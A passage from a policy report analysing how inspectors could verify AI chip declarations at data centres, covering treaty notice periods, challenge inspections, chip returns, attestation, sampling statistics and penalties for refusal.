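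That minimum holding period only helps with recent arrivals. If it lasts 30 days, a site cannot claim to have shipped out a chip it received last week, but it can still claim this about one it received a year ago. The MIRI draft covers older chips too, because it requires states to announce every planned transfer at least 14 days ahead and get approval for it. Inspectors may watch the move. If a chip is missing and no transfer was announced, its absence is a violation whatever the chip's age, unless the state can show there was an emergency. Broken chips count as working ones until the treaty's technical body has arranged to certify their destruction, so an operator cannot explain missing chips by saying it threw them away.

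In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed three kinds of inspection: periodic inspections, continuous monitoring by inspectors stationed on site, and challenge inspections prompted by suspicion. They modelled challenge inspections on those in the chemical weapons treaty. Applied to a data centre, that treaty's timetable could give an operator several days to empty a data hall before inspectors get in.

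### The 24-hour rule in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an NVIDIA chip from 2022) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. States would submit a register of these chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspectors.

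Article X deals with challenge inspections of suspected sites:

- A state can request one if there is credible information about dangerous AI activities.
- The Executive Council has to approve it by consensus.
- The state where the site is located must then grant access within 24 hours.
- During those hours, officials from a member state may inspect any people or vehicles leaving the site.
- Both the inspected state and the state that asked must approve the inspectors. The technical body keeps lists of approved people for this purpose.
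- No state has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit.

Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, the MIRI draft does not exempt people or personal cars from exit searches, so inspectors could stop an employee carrying a storage drive in a pocket. But exit searches would not stop anyone from sending the same files over the network, bringing in substitute servers, or moving equipment between rooms. The article does not say how long inspectors may stay or whether the host may cover equipment.

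The exit searches only help once officials are at the gate. If they needed six hours to get there, the 20 crews in the first section's example could remove 240 servers. The draft also does not say which member state the officials must come from, so the inspected state could send its own police.

The approval procedure is a bigger weakness. The article does not exclude the inspected state from the vote, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centre. The chemical weapons treaty gives the accused state no vote. The MIRI draft also sets no deadline for the council's decision. If the council spent a week discussing a site in China, China would have eight days' warning.

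Even a prompt challenge inspection would often come too late to catch a forbidden training run in progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would take about 28 hours. A request, a vote and a 24-hour wait could easily take longer, so challenge inspections are better suited to finding hidden chips.

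Article X requires a state to grant access but sets no penalty for refusing. Another state could raise a refusal under the treaty's dispute procedure. The accused state would then have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the state give up chips. As a last resort, the draft allows states to sabotage or bomb AI hardware when there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. Refusing an inspection is poor evidence of such an attempt, as Iraq showed, and a council that includes the offending state may never agree on sanctions.

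Baker and colleagues mention two ways to treat a party that refuses to cooperate. Other parties could presume that it has broken the underlying rule, or the agreement could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The second is safer because it does not presume that an operator with honest reasons for refusing has broken the underlying rule.

### Inspectors and cameras that stay on site

The MIRI draft relies on continuous verification at declared facilities. Methods could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning a declared job to see whether the results match. If the technical body decides that these methods don't give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. An operator that obstructed inspectors could presumably lose the use of its chips this way, which would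 be quicker than sanctions and would not require proof of a forbidden run.

Scher and colleagues point to two American precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Meat companies cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site, so they have a reason to let inspectors in quickly.

The draft makes an exception for sites that matter to national security, where the technical body might use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Armies and intelligence agencies may refuse to join without such an exception. But a government planning a forbidden training run would have good reason to carry it out at one of these sites, and inspectors would face much the same problem as they did at Iraq's presidential compounds.

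Inspectors posted only at the gates, as at Votkinsk, would learn less about a data centre than about a missile factory. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could get clues about what the chips are doing by monitoring power use, heat and network traffic from the perimeter, but would probably also need to see inside. Baker would put permanent monitors at the gates of chip factories, where the main concern is that undeclared chips could leave. In data centres, Baker suggests video cameras, including in rooms that supposedly contain no chips.

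Cameras can record what happens during the notice period if the footage is genuine, but Avellar and Grunewald worry that an operator could replace a live feed with AI-generated video. They suggest authenticating each camera with a cryptographic certificate, placing it in view of at least one other camera, and possibly adding laser scanners to detect movement around the equipment.

Where fixed cameras are impractical, an auditor could direct staff through the building by video, asking them to open particular racks or hold up a code, which is hard to fake in advance. Avellar and Grunewald propose holding these walkthroughs on a scheduled day. But because nobody has to travel, an auditor could start one within minutes of calling the site, which is much shorter notice than most physical visits allow. The auditor would see only what the camera showed.

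Baker and colleagues give inspections a smaller role. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The report lists cameras and inspections for hidden clusters among 15 supplementary methods, which it describes as too limited or too easy to evade. Inspectors first need a tip about where to look, and a developer might spread training over many small clusters.

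The six layers would still need some site visits. For example, inspectors would have to check a random sample of the tamper-evident cases around the monitoring devices. Notice matters less for this check because, if a case works as intended, an operator cannot open and reclose it without leaving a trace. But some designs would need a device for every chip, and Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around the chip features and devices until much more research is done. Until then, inspectors will have to rely more on visits that an operator can prepare for.

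In September 2026 AI companies pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company. Such a pledge does not by itself give anyone a right to enter a data centre. An evaluator at headquarters with access to internal systems might test a model before its release or learn about a planned training run. But the chips may be far away in a building that belongs to another company, and the evaluator could count them only if that company also agreed. The MIRI draft would separate these jobs, placing embedded auditors in certain high-risk organisations to check that those organisations were not doing banned research, and using other inspectors to monitor the chips.

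### Inspections that start automatically

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. International inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. The researchers therefore want a future AI treaty to rely mainly on continuous monitoring of sources such as electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services. Inspectors would visit after an anomaly or at a state's request, and would routinely visit the most important facilities.

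Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so no state would have to accuse another, which states are reluctant to do. This might also make a visit less insulting, since an honest operator could attribute it to the automatic trigger.

How well this works depends on the rate of false alarms. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide in 2023. If a monitoring system checked 1,000 sites once a week and wrongly flagged 1% of them each time, it would trigger 520 needless inspections a year, about a sixth of the IAEA's annual number of verification activities. An inspectorate could manage that, but if only five real violations a year set off the alarm, more than 99% of its visits would find nothing. Operators might then treat the visits as a nuisance and ask for more notice.

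An automatic trigger can also warn an operator that knows the threshold, perhaps before the inspectorate has looked at the data. The operator could start clearing the site at once, or cause a few harmless anomalies beforehand to learn how quickly inspectors respond. The inspectorate could keep the exact threshold secret and add some random visits, so that staying below the threshold would not rule out an inspection.

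Recruiting inspectors may also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspections might need such an engineer to decide whether an odd pattern of power use came from a forbidden training run, though not to count chips.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking chips' locations remotely. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. If the reply takes too long for the chip to be where its owner says, BIS could follow up with a video check or a visit. This method works only when the chip is running and connected to a network, so it would have missed the boxed servers in the Super Micro case.

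### Sending a chip to an embassy

Chip returns bring the equipment to the inspector instead of sending an inspector to the site. In the procedure Avellar and Grunewald describe, BIS would choose serial numbers at random from a central register. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, and would get them back after the check. If a chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or did not arrive, BIS would investigate or send inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

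The owner gets up to two days' notice, but there is no delay in getting access because American staff examine the chip in their own building. They can take as long as they like, and no escort can distract them. The host government also has less control over the timing, since no US officer has to enter a local warehouse.

Returning a chip proves that the owner could obtain it and deliver it in time, but does not fully prove that the chip was in the country when the request came. A flight from Shanghai to Singapore takes less than six hours, so an accomplice could bring a chip back in hand luggage and give it to a courier in Singapore. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier such as FedEx or DHL. Its records would show where it collected the parcel, but not where the chip had been the day before.

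A smuggler may find it harder to get the chip back than to fly it to Singapore. If the smuggler has sold chips to several buyers in China, they must find out which buyer has the one BIS asked for and persuade that buyer to take it out of a working server. This gets harder as BIS asks for more chips.

Suppose an owner has sent 10% of its chips abroad and cannot get any of them back in time. As with the boxes of replicas earlier, a random sample of 22 then has about a 90% chance of including at least one missing chip. If the owner can retrieve each missing chip in time with a probability of 80%, BIS has to ask for 114 to have the same chance. (These percentages are invented, and the second calculation treats each retrieval as independent.)

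In the Super Micro case, a request for a few chips from the diverted servers would have forced the organisers to bring them back. If US staff had tested the chips, work on the stickers would not have helped the organisers.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that chip owners could swap serial numbers or send replica chips. They recommend checking serial numbers first, then having the powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically. Besides a secure storeroom, an embassy would need a compatible server for the second check, because a GPU module taken out of its machine cannot run alone.

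The authors argue that returns would add little to the work data centres already do. They cite a study of 1,056 older NVIDIA GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year. A request for 22 chips would increase that year's removals by about half, and a request for 114 would more than triple them. The burden is therefore light only if the samples are small or rare. BIS could reduce the lost computing time by lending the owner spare chips, as the authors suggest, but technicians would still have to swap them. On rack-scale machines, where each tray holds several GPUs, removing one might require taking the whole tray out of service.

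Even a perfect return does not show what the chip has been computing or where it will go next. It also cannot reveal surplus chips, because BIS can ask only for serial numbers it already knows. Returns are a good way to look for missing chips in countries where visits are hard to arrange, but inspectors who suspect an undeclared cluster still have to enter the building.

### Unannounced visits and named escorts

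For visits to data centres, Avellar and Grunewald want the company to upload an inventory, a rack map, shipping records and other documents before the inspection. The company should also send the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. On arrival, the inspectors would check that the people they meet match that list. This check is a response to the Super Micro case, in which one defendant allegedly posed as someone from a law firm.

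They also say that inspections could be unannounced, but the company learns that a visit is coming when BIS asks for escorts' names. If BIS asks on Monday and arrives on Thursday, the company has three days to prepare, even without knowing the date.

A permanent list would avoid this. Each site could give BIS the names of people who may act as escorts and update the list when staff change, whether or not a visit is due. The missile treaties used permanent lists for inspectors, for a similar reason. Covering a site day and night would take at least five escorts. The rules would also have to specify what happens if no listed escort is there. Otherwise, the company could send its escorts home and keep the inspectors in reception until one came back.

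The same approach works for the inventory and the rack map if both are up to date. BIS's licence and export records show what a company has received in total, not what it has on site today. Data centres in the validated end-user programme must already keep inventory logs, but they report to BIS only twice a year, so an inspector who didn't request a new list before arriving might be using one almost six months old.

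## A notice and access procedure for a data centre

The procedure below is this report's own combination of rules from nuclear, chemical, missile and company inspections and newer proposals for AI. No treaty or law contains it, and its time limits are suggestions. The operator would learn of a visit when inspectors reached the gate. From then on it could not move servers or delete logs, and it would have an hour to let the inspectors into the server rooms. At the 1,250-server site in the first section, an hour is enough to move 40 servers, but not to get them out of the building unseen.

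| Step | Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standing records | The operator updates its inventory, rack map and site plan within a day of any change, and commits itself to its logs every hour | Staff rewrite records after hearing of a visit; inspectors miss a back gate, as at Fallujah |
| 2. Clearance | Inspectors already hold visas and site passes; the site lists escorts for every shift | A visa application or a request for names gives the visit away |
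| 3. Trigger | A random draw, an alarm from monitoring equipment, or a request that an independent panel approves in secret | Nobody dares to ask, or the accused party hears the debate |
| 4. Notice | On arrival, or two hours ahead if sealed cameras already cover the exits | Crews empty racks or stage replicas |
| 5. Freeze | From notice, nobody moves servers or GPU modules, or deletes logs | Staff shift equipment between rooms while inspectors wait |
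| 6. Exits | From notice, inspectors or sealed cameras watch every exit; inspectors search vehicles in both directions | Trucks carry servers out or substitutes in |
| 7. Entry | Control room within 30 minutes, server rooms within an hour, all other rooms within four hours | An argument at the gate lasts for days |
| 8. Checks | Inspectors draw a random sample after they enter, and test it | Staff prepare only the machines they expect to show |
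| 9. Refusal | A fixed penalty starts when a deadline passes | Governments debate what a refusal means while the equipment leaves |

### Before anyone travels

The inventory lists every server and GPU with its serial number, its rack position and the data needed to check its identity electronically. Inspectors would check the whole inventory when the site joined the scheme, and samples of it afterwards. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a similar registry of each AI chip's owner and location, and think it would take less than a year to set up. The first count would be the hardest part, because millions of these chips already exist and, as far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has tracked them centrally.

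Because logs are easy to delete, the operator has to commit to their contents before it receives notice. Every hour, its software would compute a hash of the new log entries and send it to the inspectorate. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file, but does not reveal what the file contains. If inspectors later ask for Tuesday's logs, the file must match Tuesday's hashes, and a missing file counts as a failed check. The operator could still tamper with the last hour of entries before notice, or record false entries from the start.

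*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies the same idea to training runs. The developer would report hashes of a run's settings, data and intermediate results, and the chips would occasionally save part of the model from their own memory. Inspectors could later repeat short stretches of the run on an isolated cluster that both sides trust and check whether the results match. This would make it much harder to misreport a finished run without being caught, but nobody had yet designed a provably secure version of the test.

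Operators may object that detailed site plans would help spies and saboteurs. States have accepted similar risks before. Baker notes that nearly all of them disclose where their nuclear power facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The operator could also send the inspectorate a plan in advance with only the outline and the exits readable, encrypt the room plans, and hand over the password when inspectors arrived. This adds no warning time, and a hash of the plan would show whether anyone had changed it.

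Most visits should be chosen at random, because then nobody has to make an accusation. Other visits would follow a request, which a panel without the accused party would have 12 hours to consider. This review gives the operator no extra warning as long as nobody tells it about the request. In the United States, the inspectorate would obtain any warrant before the team set off. A rival might use repeated requests to disrupt a competitor, so the rules could limit requested visits to four per site each year and require new evidence for each. Random visits should not count towards this limit, or an operator that had reached it would know that no more visits could come until January.

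*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, advises states to keep military hardware away from AI hardware if they can. Where the two already share a building, the state could have four hours instead of one to open the server rooms, which would give it time to screen off everything else. But 20 crews can move 120 servers around a building in the extra three hours. A site should therefore get the longer deadline only if sealed cameras cover the doors of its server rooms and the state registered it as military beforehand. Without the registration requirement, a state could declare any data centre a military site on the morning of a visit.

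### The first hour

Suppose 12 inspectors reach the example site at 09:00. The operator has declared 1,125 servers and is running another 125 that it has not declared. Two inspectors stay at each of the two vehicle exits, and the team leader starts the freeze by handing the notice to the duty manager. Two inspectors reach the control room by 09:30. The other six, including the leader, enter the server hall by 10:00.

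If all 20 crews happened to be on shift and ignored the freeze, they could remove 40 servers from the racks in that hour, leaving the other 85 in place. They would also have to hide up to 5.7 tonnes of equipment inside a building that inspectors will have searched by 13:00.

With two hours' notice, the crews would have three hours before anyone entered the hall, enough time to remove 120 of the 125. No inspector would be at the exits for the first two hours. A team that flies in from abroad may still need to give two hours' notice, for example because a host official has to meet it, but the site should then already have sealed cameras at its exits. Scher and Thiergart think a site's existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough, provided both sides can monitor them.

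Files can also leave over the network. Disconnecting the site would hurt every customer, so the freeze would instead require the operator to record how much data leaves over each outside link. The operator would at least have to explain a sudden large transfer after 09:00. The rules would also have to let inspectors search people for storage drives.

Safety is a fair reason for a short delay, since visitors should know where the high-voltage equipment and coolant lines are. Inspectors can take a safety course every year and bring their own ear defenders, so the site would only need to brief them on what has changed. That would take perhaps ten minutes, which fits within the hour. A recorded briefing would prevent the site from keeping the team in reception because its safety officer was away. During a fire or a serious coolant leak, the time limit would have to be paused, but inspectors would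 keep watching the exits, and the fire service or another outsider would confirm the emergency.

The freeze lets running jobs continue but delays repairs. At the replacement rate quoted in the previous section, a site with 10,000 chips replaces about one every eight days, so a one-day freeze would usually delay no replacements. If a failed part can't wait, staff can remove it while an inspector watches, then leave it in the room.

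Espionage is more of a worry in the control room than in the server hall. Harack and colleagues say that inspectors who rely on their own senses would see the layout, the hardware and how it is connected, which is what they came to check. They think it extremely unlikely that a walk through a data centre would reveal anything highly sensitive. But control-room screens may show customers' names and jobs. The 30-minute deadline gives staff time to lock those screens and cover the whiteboards. A dishonest administrator could also use that time to alter the logs, so the hourly hashes must exist before the 30 minutes begin.

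### How many servers to test

Inspectors need two random samples, one of inventory entries to find missing servers and one of rack positions to find undeclared ones. In the example, 85 undeclared servers remain among the 1,210 in the racks, so testing 59 random positions would find at least one about 99% of the time.

Now suppose that the operator declared all 1,250 servers, sold some of them and put replicas in their place. If a share *f* of the servers are replicas and inspectors test *m* of them, then

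probability of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ

If 5% of the items are replicas, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of including at least one. If 1% are replicas, about 300 items must be tested for the same chance.

This formula lets inspectors draw the same server twice, which they would not do. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the exact version for *k* bad items among *n*:

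1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 13 replicas among 1,250 servers, about 260 tests are enough. The paper also shows that a sample is unlikely to catch a very small fraud. Inspectors who test 10% of the items have a better than 99% chance of catching at least one bad item if 50 are bad, but only a 10% chance if only one is bad. An operator that sold one server would probably go undetected, but an inspectorate worried about training runs on thousands of chips can accept that risk.

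The sample barely needs to grow with the site if the inspectorate wants to detect a fixed percentage of replicas. When 5% of servers are replicas, 59 tests give about the same chance of finding at least one among 100,000 servers as among 1,250. But 5% of 100,000 is 5,000 servers, enough for a large training run. To have the same chance of finding at least one of 63 replicas at a site ten times the size of the example, inspectors would need nearly 600 tests.

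Baker made a rough worldwide estimate, assuming a deliberately high total of 2.5 billion AI chips. If a serious violation needed 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting it. By Baker's estimate, IAEA inspectors already examine about 140,000 items a year in physical inventories and check 25,000 seals. The workload would be of a similar order of magnitude, though nobody has tried this kind of inspection on servers.

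Neither the operator nor the inspectors should choose which servers to sample. The operator could steer the inspectors towards genuine machines, and it may suspect them of picking servers that belong to a customer they want to spy on. Once the inspectors are in the hall, each side should write down a secret number and seal it, and the two sides should then open both together. The sum of the numbers sets the starting point for a public random-number program that selects the servers. Neither side controls the result as long as each commits to its number before seeing the other's. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also suggests inspecting only the largest clusters, and perhaps only randomly chosen chips or racks, to protect trade secrets.

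If one test takes a pair of inspectors 15 minutes (an invented figure), three pairs would finish 59 servers in about five hours, or by 15:00. A sample of 260 would take them almost 22 hours. Several smaller visits may suit everyone better than one long one. If 1% of the servers are replicas and stay in place between visits, 59 tests on each of four random visits give a 91% chance of finding at least one.

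### Attestation and its limits

The arithmetic holds only if a test can distinguish a replica from a working server. If inspectors only read stickers and the replicas carry the right ones, testing all 1,250 would find no replicas. If opening the lid exposes half of the replicas, the chance of finding one in 59 tests falls from 95% to 78%, and inspectors need 119 tests to bring it back to 95%.

Attestation gives a much better test. It works like this:

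1. At the factory, the maker puts a unique secret key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. The inspector sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs that number with its secret key.
4. The inspector checks the signature with the public key, and then checks that the inventory lists this chip in this rack.

A dummy cannot respond, a genuine server with another machine's sticker gives the wrong identity, and a recording of an earlier response fails because the number is new. On a running cluster, software could in principle query all 10,000 chips over the network, and inspectors would use the sample to confirm that the machines responding were in the room.

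Whoever extracts a chip's secret key can make another device impersonate it. Scher and Thiergart note that NVIDIA's H100 has such a key, but they think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states. Extracting a key takes far more skill than moving a label with a hair dryer, so attestation would still have been a great improvement in the Super Micro case. An inspectorate also has to trust the chip's maker, which may be a company in the rival country. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on reports generated by the chips themselves.

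An operator without the key could instead have the replica relay the inspector's number to the real chip abroad and return its answer. Timing the reply can help expose a distant relay, because light in optical fibre takes about 40 milliseconds to travel 4,000 km and back, but it would not expose a relay to the building next door. Inspectors could disconnect the server from the network and question it directly, or give it a heavy calculation and check that its power draw rises towards the 14.3 kW of a real DGX B200. A replica with a hidden radio and a heater could pass part of this test, so inspectors should also open a few of the servers.

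Attestation can also report which firmware, or built-in software, a chip is running. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* warns that an operator might install the required monitoring firmware only shortly before an inspection. The remedy is to have chips attest at an earlier date that they are running it. Attestation does not show what a chip has been computing, though, and inspectors cannot use it on surplus servers they have not found.

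Operators have good reason not to let inspectors plug devices into their servers. A faulty or malicious device could damage a machine or install spyware, and Harack and colleagues warn that any added hardware can bring new weaknesses. The two sides could examine a set of test equipment together and keep it at the site under both sides' seals. Site staff would connect it while inspectors watched. This arrangement would give the operator no extra warning of an inspection. If the team has to bring new equipment, staff might need two hours to examine it, but the other inspectors can enter and count the racks in the meantime.

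A server in the sample may also hold a customer's data. Staff would have perhaps 30 minutes to move the job to another server and clear the memory while an inspector stood at the rack. The inspector's presence would prevent them from swapping the server, but they could still erase signs of a forbidden job. To protect evidence about the job, the operator would immediately copy the relevant logs into an encrypted store that opens only with both the operator's key and the inspectorate's. The two sides could then argue for weeks over who may read the copy without giving anyone more time to delete it.

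Taking 59 servers out of use for 45 minutes each loses about 44 server-hours from the site's annual total of almost 11 million. The loss may be higher, because one training job can occupy the whole site and stop when it loses a server. Even if all 1,250 servers stood idle for the five hours of testing, the site would lose about 0.06% of its annual computing time. Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day, and estimated a worldwide loss of 0.006% of economic output, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections.

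### Servers shown twice

Suppose an operator has two data centres, each with 1,250 declared servers, and has sold 125 of the 2,500. Inspectors visit site A on Monday and site B on Wednesday. On Monday night the operator loads 125 servers at A, which takes a little over six hours through one loading bay, and drives them to B. If the inspectors count machines or read labels, both sites appear to have all their declared servers.

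Attestation would expose this version of the trick, because the servers from A would report identities listed in A's inventory. With 125 of them at B, a sample of 59 would almost certainly include one. The operator could try to avoid detection by reporting a transfer on Tuesday, so the rules should forbid transfers between its sites from the first notice until the last visit.

Surplus servers are harder to detect. An operator could keep 125 undeclared machines at B while inspectors were at A, then move them to A before Wednesday. Attestation does not help, because inspectors would test only the machines at the site they were visiting. They have to visit both sites at once or make sure that nothing leaves B while they are at A.

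Two simultaneous visits need 24 inspectors instead of 12. A rule that needs fewer inspectors would extend the freeze to all the operator's sites as soon as it received notice at one of them, with sealed cameras at their exits. Inspectors could order a video walkthrough of the second site within minutes. The freeze would not cover a data centre owned by a cooperating company, so inspectors would also need the chip registry and a minimum holding period for newly arrived chips. Inside one building, they can seal the door of each hall after inspecting it.

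An operator running a forbidden job at A could transfer it to B over the network before the team reached the control room. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that developers will be able to train a model across several sites with little loss of efficiency. To find out what the chips are computing, inspectors therefore need logs from every site for the same hours.

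### What removed servers leave behind

Taking out a server changes several records, and outsiders hold some of them.

| Record | What a removal changes | Who controls it | Whether the operator can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main electricity meter | Load falls | Usually the electricity company | Not directly, but heaters or private generators can disguise the fall |
| Power and cooling readings for each rack | Load and heat fall at one position | Operator | Yes, unless it has already sent hashes of them |
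| Network logs | A connection drops at a recorded time | Operator; outside carriers hold traffic totals | Its own logs only |
| Rack positions | Slots are empty, cables hang loose | Operator | Yes, with replicas |
| Purchase, shipping and customs records | The records no longer match the racks | Seller, carrier and customs; operator has copies | Its own copies only |
| Door logs and video | Crews and trolleys appear | Operator or a security contractor | Yes, but a gap in the record is suspicious |

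The electricity meter is the hardest for the operator to change, but losing 63 servers would reduce the site's maximum load by only 0.9 MW, or 5%. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a site's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips. They warn that this is difficult at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary computers. The comparison works better for detecting surplus servers at a site with uniform hardware. The 1,125 declared servers in the earlier example can draw at most 16.1 MW, so if the server halls drew 17 MW, the operator would have to explain what else was running.

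Inspectors can also check one record against another. The rack readings, plus cooling and other building loads, should add up to the figure on the electricity company's meter. If an operator edits the rack readings to hide a removal, the total won't match the meter unless the operator also runs heaters to use the missing power. Heaters don't produce network traffic, so the operator would have to fake that too.

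Purchase records show how many servers the site should have, even after someone has emptied the racks. Avellar and Grunewald propose picking chips at random and tracing each from the manufacturer to its final building through contracts, shipping manifests and the receiving site's records. They expect this to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication, since more sophisticated ones can forge documents or hide behind shell companies. They add that an inspector without serial numbers can still compare the size of the building with the number of chips bought. If a company has bought a very large number of chips and its only data centre is too small to hold them, someone should ask where the rest are.

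These records can show roughly when a missing server left, but not where it went. If it left at 09:20 on the day of the inspection, the operator has broken the freeze, whatever its reason.

### When the operator refuses

The penalties for a missed deadline could follow a fixed scale:

- **At the missed deadline:** the inspectorate records a procedural breach and tests every server instead of a sample.
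- **After four hours:** suppliers stop delivering AI chips to any of the operator's sites.
- **After 24 hours:** the operator must shut down the site's AI servers until inspectors have finished.

At 15 minutes a server, three pairs of inspectors would need 104 hours to test all 1,250 servers. That would be a burden on an operator that deliberately kept the team waiting, but the inspectorate should be able to waive the requirement if the delay was accidental, such as when somebody lost a key. Inspectors could check a shutdown from outside the building. Scher and Thiergart suggest measuring the building's power supply, allowing for any generators on site, and possibly using thermal cameras.

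The penalty for refusing an inspection has to cost the operator more than the inspection would. Suppose the 125 hidden servers are worth $50 million and the site's chips rent for $2 an hour each (both figures are invented). The operator would lose $480,000 a day in rent during a shutdown, so it could refuse for more than 100 days before losing as much as the servers were worth. The delivery ban would be a stronger threat to a company that still wanted chips. A regulator would have to threaten any other company with something such as the loss of its operating licence.

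A hostile inspectorate could abuse automatic penalties by provoking a refusal in order to close a competitor. Baker and colleagues urge caution with systems that both detect and punish violations, and suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement. The delivery ban is easy to reverse, so it could start automatically, but the shutdown should need the agreement of several parties, excluding the operator's own government. If that government blocks the visit, the company should face the same scale of penalties, much as BIS's 60-day policy penalises a company for its government's delay. Otherwise the company and the ministry could each blame the other while the crews worked.

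### Three versions compared

The procedure relies on short-notice visits. An inspectorate could instead announce its visits and rely on sensors and cameras between them, or station people at the gates all year. The table compares the three approaches for the example site, using the pay range from the previous section, $80,000 to $130,000 per inspector, and assumed staffing levels.

| | Announced visits with continuous monitoring | Short-notice visits | Resident inspectors |
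|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people for three days a year, plus a fifth of an analyst's time | 12 people for two days, four times a year | About 17 people, for two gates day and night |
| Annual pay | $23,000–37,000, plus equipment | $35,000–57,000, plus travel | $1.4–2.2 million, plus housing |
| 5% replicas, tested with attestation | 95% in a sample of 59, unless the operator brings the real servers back | Over 99% across four samples of 59 | Likely to see the real servers leave |
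| Surplus servers on site for 90 days | Almost none from visits; depends on the cameras | 68% chance that a visit falls in that time | Likely to see them arrive |
| Surplus servers on site for ten days | The same | 10% | The same |

Resident inspectors detect the most, but their salaries would total about 40 times those of a programme of short-notice visits. Covering 100 sites would take 1,700 inspectors, or 17 per site. They make sense at a few very large data centres, where 17 salaries are tiny compared with the cost of the chips. They would still need access to the halls to test for replicas that were already there when they arrived.

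Announced visits are the cheapest option if the monitoring works. One monitoring tool is a worldwide network of servers that estimates chips' locations by timing their replies. According to Avellar and Grunewald, it would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. Spread over 1,000 sites, the annual cost is at most $12,500 each. But an operator could use fast private fibre to disguise a chip's location, or take control of one of the timing servers. An announced visit will find little if the monitoring fails.

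Short-notice visits need the least new technology. Ansari rates physical inspections as possible now, though they take a lot of labour and leave the site unobserved between visits. Ansari also cites Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for AI audits. Its top level combines short-notice visits with attestation, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring, which Brundage and colleagues did not yet consider technically or organisationally feasible. An inspectorate could still begin with four surprise visits a year, inspecting servers with the lids off, and add attestation and sealed cameras as it came to trust them.
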